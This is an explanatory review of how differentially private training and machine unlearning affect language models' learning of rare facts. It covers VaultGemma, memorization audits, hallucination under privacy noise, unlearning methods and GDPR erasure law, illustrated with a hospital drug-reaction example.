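Factual recall suffered most, as it did when Merullo and colleagues edited memorization out of a trained model. But the drop on HellaSwag shows that other abilities suffered too. The small drop on Social IQa is only weak reassurance, because Gemma 3 beats guessing by just 16 points there. The two models also differ in their training data and methods, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

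Answers to trivia questions usually appear in many documents, so a differentially private model should do worse on facts that appear only once. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post about VaultGemma, say the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in a single sequence. It can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of how many sequences that takes. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 of some 13 billion sequences, with a noise strength of 0.61. By the signal-to-noise formula for DP-SGD, a fact's signal equals the accumulated noise when about 50 sequences push the model in the same direction. This assumes each sequence is only about that fact, so a fact that takes up one sentence in each would need more sequences.

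### One person in many sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each training sequence rather than to each person. A long medical history might fill eight sequences, which would weaken the worst-case guarantee for that patient from ε = 2 to ε = 16. Copies also weaken it, because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and each copy counts as a separate unit. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where developers can match data to users.

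The test on a million passages probably included few that appear many times. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) therefore tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. In one case VaultGemma completed a long string of random-looking characters, which it was very unlikely to have produced by chance.

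This doesn't break the guarantee, which never covered all the copies of a repeated text as a single unit. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't count the copies in it. They also used 200 simple prompts to look for personal details and found two answers that matched real people, but they don't treat this as proof of memorization.

Private fine-tuning has given stronger protection in practice than its formal guarantee implies. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. With ordinary training, two of their four models revealed at least half of the details that appeared ten times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the models revealed any details, even those that appeared 50 times. The guarantee covered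 single training examples, so the formal bound for a detail that appeared 50 times was ε = 250, which rules out almost nothing.

A model trained with differential privacy that can't complete an email address after training on 50 copies of it might also fail to learn a drug reaction from 50 records. The reaction could be easier to learn, though, because the model may have learned something about related drugs, while an email address is mostly arbitrary.

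### What more computing power and data would change

McKenna, Huang and colleagues measured how private training improves with scale in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise. For a given amount of computing power, the best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, because private training needs much of that power for large batches. Extra computing power sometimes barely helped unless the researchers also added data or loosened the privacy guarantee.

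These laws predict average error, and rare facts may not follow the average. If a developer doubles the training text and the number of sequences that mention a reaction also doubles, the reaction's signal becomes about twice as clear at the same ε. If none of the new text mentions the reaction, the extra data brings little direct benefit.

Better public pretraining is another way to improve private models. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing the mix of public text before private fine-tuning. On a collection of company emails, with each user as the privacy unit, the method lowered perplexity by about 13% compared with an even mix at ε = 1. The model had only 355 million parameters, and perplexity is another average measure. Private pretraining seems to have advanced more slowly, since Noor and colleagues were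 still using VaultGemma as their example in November 2026.

### False statements after private training

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether private training leads language models to state more falsehoods. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that they selected as new to the model.

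They then gave each model an article's title and had it write the article. Another language model split the result into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The scores below are the average percentage of claims that it judged correct.

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned only on older articles | 30.3 | 52.6 |
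| Fine-tuned on the new articles, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the new articles, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the new articles, no privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

The private models stated more falsehoods than the ordinary fine-tuned model, but about as many as models that had never seen the new articles. Privacy therefore mainly kept the models from learning much from the new material. One score, for AI articles at ε = 8, is lower than before fine-tuning, but Ramesh and colleagues say this could be statistical noise. Private fine-tuning did no clear damage to what GPT-J had already learned. On 250 older articles, every version scored between 29.5 and 30.6.

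The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy noise. The ordinary model trained in batches of 8 and the private models in batches of 4,096, so the ordinary model received about 380 times as many updates. Large batches are normal in private training, and having fewer updates is one of its practical drawbacks, but a better-tuned private run might have learned more.

Human ratings suggest that the automatic scores understate the problem. Five computer science students checked claims from 30 pairs of AI articles. Each pair had one article from the ordinary model and one from the model with ε = 16. Among the pairs with higher automatic scores, the source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Among the lower-scoring pairs, the figures were 19% and 9%. The gap was smaller when the students judged whether claims were true, regardless of the source.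 On that measure, the models scored 0.51 and 0.43 in the first group and almost the same in the second.

Common measures of quality can miss these errors. The private models' text often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model's, meaning it was more predictable, but it was less accurate. A hospital that monitored only perplexity might think private fine-tuning had worked.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran the writing test on VaultGemma and other pretrained models.

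| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Older Wikipedia articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

The most striking result is that VaultGemma and GPT-2 XL scored about the same on the science articles, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included them and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, before any of them existed. VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 XL on AI topics, perhaps because so many web pages discuss AI. This shows that a private model can learn recent facts. No model trained without differential privacy matches VaultGemma in both size and training data. Gemma 2 2B shares its training mixture but is about twice as large.

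### Why private models don't simply leave facts out

The private versions of GPT-J made false statements where they had failed to learn a fact, although a model could instead write less or state that it lacked the information. They made about 10 claims per AI article, compared with 11 for the ordinary version. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system for designing algorithms, they described a video game and invented details such as its two types of enemies.

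Part of the explanation applies to all language models. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that even perfect training data can lead to false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, which a model can't work out from other facts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the facts in future text will be missing from the training data. The share of training documents whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of how common such missing facts will be.
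2. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match real frequencies. It therefore has to give roughly that share of its probability to statements it has never seen.
3. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false statements.

For a training set of n documents, they prove that with at least 99% probability

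rate of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Suppose a calibrated model trains on a million posts about lunches. Half the posts each contain a fact that appears in no other post, and there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact. At least 0.5 − 0.003 − 0.007, or about 49%, of the model's statements about lunches will be false.

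The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and that the model writes without a prompt. Later work extends the proof. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adapts the estimate to models that can decline to answer, and *Innovation* (2026) shows that if any facts are missing from the data, a calibrated model must give some probability to statements that are not in the data.

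Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the hallucination rate doesn't account for privacy, but a rough extension shows why privacy could raise it. Suppose half of the training documents contain a fact that appears once, and another 30% contain one that appears two to nine times. The bound for an ordinary calibrated model is then about 50%. If a private model can't learn any fact that appears fewer than ten times, all of these facts are effectively unseen, and the same reasoning gives a bound of about 80%.

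A model can avoid the bound through helpful miscalibration, such as putting extra probability on statements it has seen. Ramesh and colleagues argue that privacy noise has the opposite effect because it spreads probability over more alternatives. They illustrated this with a simple model that learns which word follows which. They trained it on 200 statements about who ate what and where, drawn from 2,000 true ones among 25,000 possible combinations. The model produced more falsehoods as they added more noise to its word counts.

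The private versions of GPT-J also spread their probability over more words. On older articles this did little harm, because the most likely words mostly stayed the same. On new articles the most likely words differed more between the private and ordinary models, and the private models made more errors. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the spreading caused the errors, since a model that hasn't learned a fact would spread its probability anyway.

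Training also does little to teach these models to stop when they lack a fact, because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, writers of ordinary text rarely break off to admit ignorance. GPT-J was trained on thousands of examples of encyclopedic style, but perhaps only one that said what AlphaEvolve is. The noise added for privacy leaves the common style mostly intact but removes much of the rare content, so the model writes a fluent article with invented facts.

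Kalai and Vempala say that training models after pretraining can reduce false statements, though it makes the models less well calibrated. Ramesh and colleagues expect that training their models to express uncertainty could help, but they didn't try it, so their results are for models without this standard safeguard.

### How often a fact must recur

In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues controlled how often each fact appeared. They invented facts about imaginary places, such as the capital of "Zephyria", and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, with five facts at each frequency. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model assigned the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

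| ε | Repetitions per pass needed by pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 1 |
| 1,311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both figures) |
| 30 | 60 |
| 13 or 6 | more than 60 |

At ε of 13 or below, the model learned no facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. GPT-2 trained from random weights did worse, needing 30 repetitions at ε = 1,311 and learning nothing at the stricter settings.

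The privacy guarantee itself doesn't require results this poor for rare facts. The training set had only about 580 examples per pass, so a fact repeated 60 times made up a tenth of the data, and a simple private count could easily detect something that common. The failure more likely comes from using DP-SGD on a tiny data set in batches of 64, since private training works best with very large batches. VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2 with batches 8,000 times as large.

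*PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) works out what the guarantee requires. In its system, a program proposes statements without looking at the private data, then counts the records that support each one and adds noise to each count. It issues a statement only if the noisy count is high enough.

Suppose the hospital wants to issue the statement "this drug can cause this reaction" if at least one record supports it. It accepts a 1% chance of issuing the statement when no record does. At ε = 1, Takahashi and Hiraoka's formula gives these limits for any private method:

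| Supporting records | Highest possible chance of issuing the statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99% |

For a single statement, eight patients are therefore enough, far fewer than GPT-2 needed. Checking many statements can require many more. If a thousand statements share a total ε of 1, Takahashi and Hiraoka's basic method needs about 7,800 supporting records for the same 99% chance. This figure assumes the worst case, in which one record can support any combination of statements. Few patients have more than one or two drug reactions, and Takahashi and Hiraoka note that other methods can use this kind of structure.

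This system can give no answer instead of a false one, but it can't recover a fact that only one record supports. For the next patient with the rare reaction, no answer is still safer than a confident denial, as long as her doctor takes it as a reason to investigate and not as a sign that the drug is safe.

### Public knowledge and private detail

Most of the measured losses concern public knowledge, such as trivia answers and the contents of Wikipedia, which needs no protection. VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score is thus partly the result of protecting text unnecessarily. To recover this knowledge, developers can repeat public facts in the training data, since copies count as separate units and the repetition harms nobody's privacy. They can train on public text without a privacy guarantee if they are confident that it contains nothing personal. They can also let the model look facts up in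 a datastore, which Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports as a way to reduce false statements.

Phone numbers and email addresses are the opposite case, because differential privacy is meant to keep a model from learning them. In both Noor and colleagues' result and Ramesh and colleagues' result, the model didn't learn an arbitrary fact from a few dozen examples, which is a success in the first case and a failure in the second. The guarantee depends only on how many units contain a fact, not on whether the fact is useful or private, so a model may learn a phone number that appears on a thousand web pages and miss a medical warning that appears on one.

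The hard case is a fact that is useful to everyone but known only from one person's record, such as the first patient's reaction to a drug. If the hospital repeats her record 50 times in the training data, the model may learn the reaction, but it may also learn the rest of the record, and she loses her privacy protection. With her consent, the hospital could instead remove the personal details and publish the link between the drug and the reaction. Once textbooks and safety notices repeat the link, a private model can learn it from them. Until then, a model with a strict privacy guarantee for each patient will almost certainly miss it.

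None of these experiments tested an emergency, so it is uncertain how much this would matter in one. They used trivia, encyclopedia articles and imaginary capitals, mostly with models of 6 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might recognize the danger from general medical knowledge even if it had never learned the particular reaction, but it might also produce a more convincing wrong answer.

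## What deleting training examples does to performance on rare cases

A model trained without differential privacy can learn a drug reaction from a single patient, but the hospital may have to remove that knowledge if the patient asks it to delete her record. If unlearning matches retraining, the model's expected accuracy on a deleted record falls by that record's memorization score. The drop is therefore zero when other records support the same answer and largest when none do.

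### One request, ten unrelated requests and ten from one disease

The patient's reaction affects about 20 patients in a million. Her record raises their chance of a correct warning by 70 percentage points, so deleting it causes about 14 more missed reactions per million patients. Deleting one record of a common rash causes almost no additional missed reactions.

Suppose ten patients ask for deletion, each the only one on record with a different reaction of the same rarity. None of their records helps the model predict the other nine reactions, so the losses add up to about 140 more missed reactions per million patients. Average accuracy falls by only 0.014 percentage points, which an ordinary test wouldn't detect. Deleting ten random patients' records would usually cause far fewer misses, because in Feldman's Zipf example fewer than two of the ten would be singletons.

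The calculation is different if the ten patients all have the same disease and nobody else in the data has it. Ten cases in 50,000 records suggest that the disease affects about 200 patients in a million. The accuracy figures in this table are invented.

| Records left | Accuracy on new patients with the disease | Missed cases per million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 6 |
| 5 | 95% | 10 |
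| 2 | 88% | 24 |
| 1 | 80% | 40 |
| 0 | 10% | 180 |

Deleting the first record barely affects performance, since nine similar records remain and each patient's memorization score is below 0.01. The ten scores add up to a predicted loss of less than 10 points, but deleting all ten records lowers performance by 87 points, 70 of them from the last deletion. A hospital that judged each request by the patient's initial memorization score would therefore not foresee this loss. Such requests could easily arrive together, for example if a patients' association urged its members to withdraw after a data breach.

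*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) uses a similar situation to prove a limit on accuracy. If one permitted deletion request can remove every informative record, very different underlying truths leave the same data, which gives the unlearned model no basis for distinguishing them.

Deleting one patient's data also puts the privacy of the remaining patients at greater risk. In the Gaussian task that Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu studied, cutting the number of patients from ten to five quadruples the information an accurate model must hold about each one.

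### Unavoidable losses and damage from the method

Retraining a large model for every request is expensive, so most research concerns approximate unlearning. Its effect on any group of cases has two parts:

total loss = (original accuracy − retrained accuracy) + (retrained accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

The first part is the unavoidable loss from forgetting, and the second is the method's error. A positive error means the method has damaged something retraining would have kept, and a negative error means it has left some of the deleted knowledge in place. Suppose retraining would cut the next patient's chance of a warning from 80% to 10%, but an approximate method cuts it only to 45%. The next patient benefits, but the hospital hasn't fully honoured the deletion request.

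In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten participants jointly train an image classifier on CIFAR-100, with the classes spread unevenly among them. One participant then withdrew, and the researchers ranked the withdrawn images by how much the model's accuracy on them depended on that participant's data.

| Accuracy after deletion | Most memorized 5% of deleted images | Least memorized 80% | New images |
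|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 21.7% | 65.3% | 63.9% |
| FedMemPrune, the paper's method | 27.3% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Six earlier methods | 43–56% | 57–65% | 47–62% |

The retrained model did about as well on the least memorized images as on new ones, so deleting most of the withdrawn data created no particular weakness. Its low score on the most memorized 5% is partly a result of how the images were ranked, since the ranking used the accuracy of retrained models.

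Models treated with the earlier methods still recognized about half of the most memorized images, and were 2 to 17 points less accurate on new images than retrained models. A hospital using one of these methods could lose accuracy and still fail to delete the data. FedMemPrune resets the parameters that the remaining participants' data hardly change, then trains briefly on that data. Its results were much closer to those of retraining, and it took about half the time.

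The team also ran a version with the classes spread evenly, in which the retrained model scored 81% on the deleted images but only 62% on new ones. A model trained on neither set should score about the same on both, so the results from the uneven version are safer to rely on.

### Why unusual records are harder to remove

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning on sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high memorization scores. Each unlearning method received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the deleted images. The score combined accuracy on the deleted images, the remaining images and new ones. For example, a model that is 20 points off on the deleted images, exact on the remaining images and 5 points off on new ones scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.76.

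Most unlearning methods did worse on more memorized images. On the least memorized images, even the original model with no unlearning scored well, as the definition of memorization predicts. Two methods that train the model on false labels did better on more memorized images. They sharply lower accuracy on the deleted images, which is correct for memorized images but not for images that a retrained model would still recognize.

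This suggests choosing the deletion method according to how strongly the model memorized each record. For a mixed set of CIFAR-10 images to be deleted, Zhao and colleagues left the least memorized third alone, further trained the model on the remaining data for the middle third, and used false labels only for the most memorized third. The combination scored 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the best single method applied to the whole set. It also performed almost as well as retraining on a simple test of whether an attacker could tell that the deleted images had been in the training data. A stronger attack might still detect the images that the researchers left alone.

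Tests of unlearning in language models usually delete random examples, which seldom include unusual ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, examined the consequences using emails from the company Enron. Houston's telephone area code appears 135,307 times in the collection and Allentown's only once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples, then tried to remove 100 of them in three versions of the test:

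- random emails
- the same emails with each area code changed to the rarest one
- real emails with the rarest area codes

The table shows how much better an attacker could tell deleted emails from unseen ones when attacking the unlearned model rather than a retrained one. Each value is the difference between the attacker's two scores as a proportion of the score against the retrained model, and the ideal value is zero.

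| Method | Random emails | Area code changed | Real rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| SCRUB | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Changing only three digits in each email raised the leakage by about half, so the rare digits must be responsible. NegGrad+ and SCRUB, which push the model away from the deleted text while training it on the remaining data, removed very little of the trace. Rongzhe Wei and colleagues limited each method to the computation needed for ten passes over the deleted emails, so a longer run might have removed more.

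The pattern mostly held for Llama-2 7B, a larger model. One exception was gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the deleted text. It overshot so far that its error was larger for random emails than for rare ones. Langevin unlearning offered the best balance of privacy and performance. It adds noise during unlearning and also during the original training, much as DP-SGD does, so it may also bring some of the losses on rare cases that come with private training.

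### Damage to cases that should survive

Unlearning methods can also remove too much. In *FaLW*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied deletion requests that concentrate on a few classes, as one customer's shopping history might. They removed the influence of 30% of the images in CIFAR-100 from a trained classifier. In the most uneven test, a version of their method brought overall accuracy on the deleted images within about 1 point of that of a model retrained without them. But on deleted images from the classes with the fewest requests, its accuracy was 19 points below the retrained model's. Adding a correction for those classes reduced the gap to 13 points.

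These classes were rare among the deletion requests but not in the training data, so most of their images remained and the model should still have recognized them. In the hospital, this would be like 500 patients with rashes and three with heart attacks requesting deletion, and the model then getting worse at recognizing heart attacks even though it still had thousands of other examples of them.

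Some definitions of successful unlearning encourage this kind of damage. In *Position: Instance-Level Difficulty*, Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues removed images one at a time and found that some were much harder to remove than others, a difference that an average success rate hides. One of their measures of difficulty is how much general performance the model loses by the time it misclassifies the deleted image. But a model retrained without a typical image would still classify it correctly, so forcing an error on that image does needless harm.

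Making a model forget some texts can also worsen its performance on others. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) used gradient ascent to try to remove either 512 ordinary sentence pairs or 512 strings of ten random characters from a translation model with 220 million parameters. One pass over the random strings hardly affected translation quality, but the model still assigned them higher probability than strings it had never been trained on. When the ordinary sentences were targeted, the model forgot them quickly and its translations got worse.

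The reason seems to be that the model also partly forgot similar training sentences that nobody had asked to remove. Similar sentences from outside the training data were hardly affected. Retraining without the 512 sentence pairs would have avoided the problem, since removing so few from more than 4.5 million should make no noticeable difference to translation.

The two kinds of performance loss therefore tend to come from deleting different kinds of records. Deleting an ordinary record should not reduce performance, though a crude method can make the model worse on similar records. When the record is isolated, deletion does less damage elsewhere, but the model must lose anything it learned only from that record.

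It may be hard to predict which other records a deletion will affect. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on personal details in the Enron emails and found that forgetting spread between details with similar gradients (a correlation of 0.73), while who had emailed whom predicted almost none of the spread (−0.04). If medical records behave the same way, a doctor could not tell from patients' charts which other warnings to recheck after a deletion, so the hospital would have to test the model. *PrivUn* also found that most of the methods it tested changed mainly a model's final layers, so an attacker could recover supposedly deleted details by fine-tuning the model.

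### When similar records remain

Even complete retraining may leave a deleted record recoverable if similar records remain in the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Forgetting Similar Samples*, 2026) added altered versions of certain images to the training data, then deleted the originals and retrained from scratch. An attack on the retrained model still produced images very like the deleted ones. The same attack failed after retraining when the training data contained no altered versions. Language models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern when paraphrases of a deleted question and answer remained, though the researchers tested only approximate unlearning methods on those models.

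Xu and colleagues regard this as a failure to remove the record's full influence, and for images they suggest also removing the most similar examples. Jiaheng Wei and colleagues disagree, arguing that unlearning should keep whatever the remaining data also support, partly because removing it would penalize participants whose data happen to be similar.

The disagreement matters most for rare diseases. If one of the ten patients asks for deletion and the hospital also removes the most similar records, it may remove all ten. Accuracy would then fall from 97% to 10%, whereas removing only the one patient's records would lower it by less than a point. The retraining standard doesn't require removing the other nine patients' records, because they haven't asked for deletion. It does require the hospital to find every record of the patient who did ask, including copies and paraphrases. Relatives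 are a harder case. A sister's genetic record may still reveal a good deal about the patient, but deleting it would override the sister's own choice.

### What a system must keep in order to forget

A trained model may not contain enough information to undo its own training. Suppose the hospital's model issues a warning at or above the lowest dose at which any patient has had a reaction:

1. The lowest such dose on record is 40 mg, and the model stores only that number.
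2. The patient who reacted at 40 mg asks for deletion. Retraining would raise the threshold to the next lowest dose, 55 mg.
3. The number 55 appears nowhere in the model, so the hospital can make the change only if it has kept that record elsewhere.
4. The patient who reacted at 55 mg may ask next. To be ready for any series of requests, the hospital needs the whole list of doses.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies systems that have only the trained model and the records to forget. It shows that simple threshold learners like this one can need as much information as the entire data set contains to be ready for any deletion request. A system built for easy deletion may therefore have to store more personal data than one that was never meant to forget. In this example, deleting the patient at the threshold removes the warning for everyone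 who takes between 40 and 55 mg, while deleting any other patient changes nothing.

*Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) proves that for rules that single out one possible input, such as one particular drug, the extra information stored must grow in proportion to the number of possible inputs. Its alternative is to let people hold the extra information themselves, in small "tickets" that they return with their deletion requests. A hospital using this scheme would depend on patients keeping their tickets for years.

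Another approach is to store less data. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) proposes protecting people only against an attacker who sees what the system has stored, instead of one who might know all the remaining data. Its classification method selects which examples to use, and a system that stores fewer records has less to undo. This is likely to help least with rare cases, because there is good reason for a selective system to keep unusual records.

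Exact deletion can also expose other people. When the threshold moves from 40 to 55 mg, anyone who compares the two versions of the model learns that another patient reacted at 55 mg. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a very small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole data set just by requesting deletions, even from a system that perfectly imitates retraining. The paper proposes a new definition that protects the people who remain, and shows that it still allows sums and statistical learning.

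### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased on several grounds, such as withdrawing the consent its use depended on. The article doesn't mention trained models. One of its exceptions covers processing necessary for public health, which can include ensuring that medicines are safe. A hospital that monitors drug reactions under a specific EU or national law might therefore be able to refuse a patient's erasure request.

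Another exception covers scientific research, if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A hospital might be able to argue this for the only known case of a reaction, but hardly for one rash among thousands. So the exception is easiest to use against erasure requests from the people whose records are most identifiable.

Whether erasure extends to the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out a test for this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under this test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract the data from the model and an insignificant risk that someone could obtain it through queries, even unintentionally. Regulators have to judge each model individually.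 A model that has memorized even a few singletons in recoverable form may therefore count as personal data, even if it reveals little about everyone else.

In a discussion paper that July, Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued instead that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs, not to the model. On that view, the operator could meet an erasure request by controlling the system's output.

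In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a compromise for sensitive data that enters AI training unintentionally. Developers would have to remove such data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from revealing it. The proposal would not help a hospital that deliberately trains on medical records.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data the company had collected from children. Both orders were penalties for misusing data, so they don't establish that a company must retrain a model whenever one person asks it to delete their data.

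*Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a July 2025 discussion between regulators and four academic researchers. The researchers agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning. Developers seem to rely mostly on output filters, though one researcher pointed out that users can get around them. Saving deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining would be cheaper than handling them individually, but another researcher thought companies might hesitate because removing a lot of data could make the model worse.

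A filter that blocks the first patient's name and history doesn't remove what the model learned about the reaction, so the next patient will probably still get a correct warning. Retraining without the first patient's record makes a correct warning unlikely. But with the filter, that record still shapes the model's answers, and someone who obtained the model without the filter might be able to recover part of the record.
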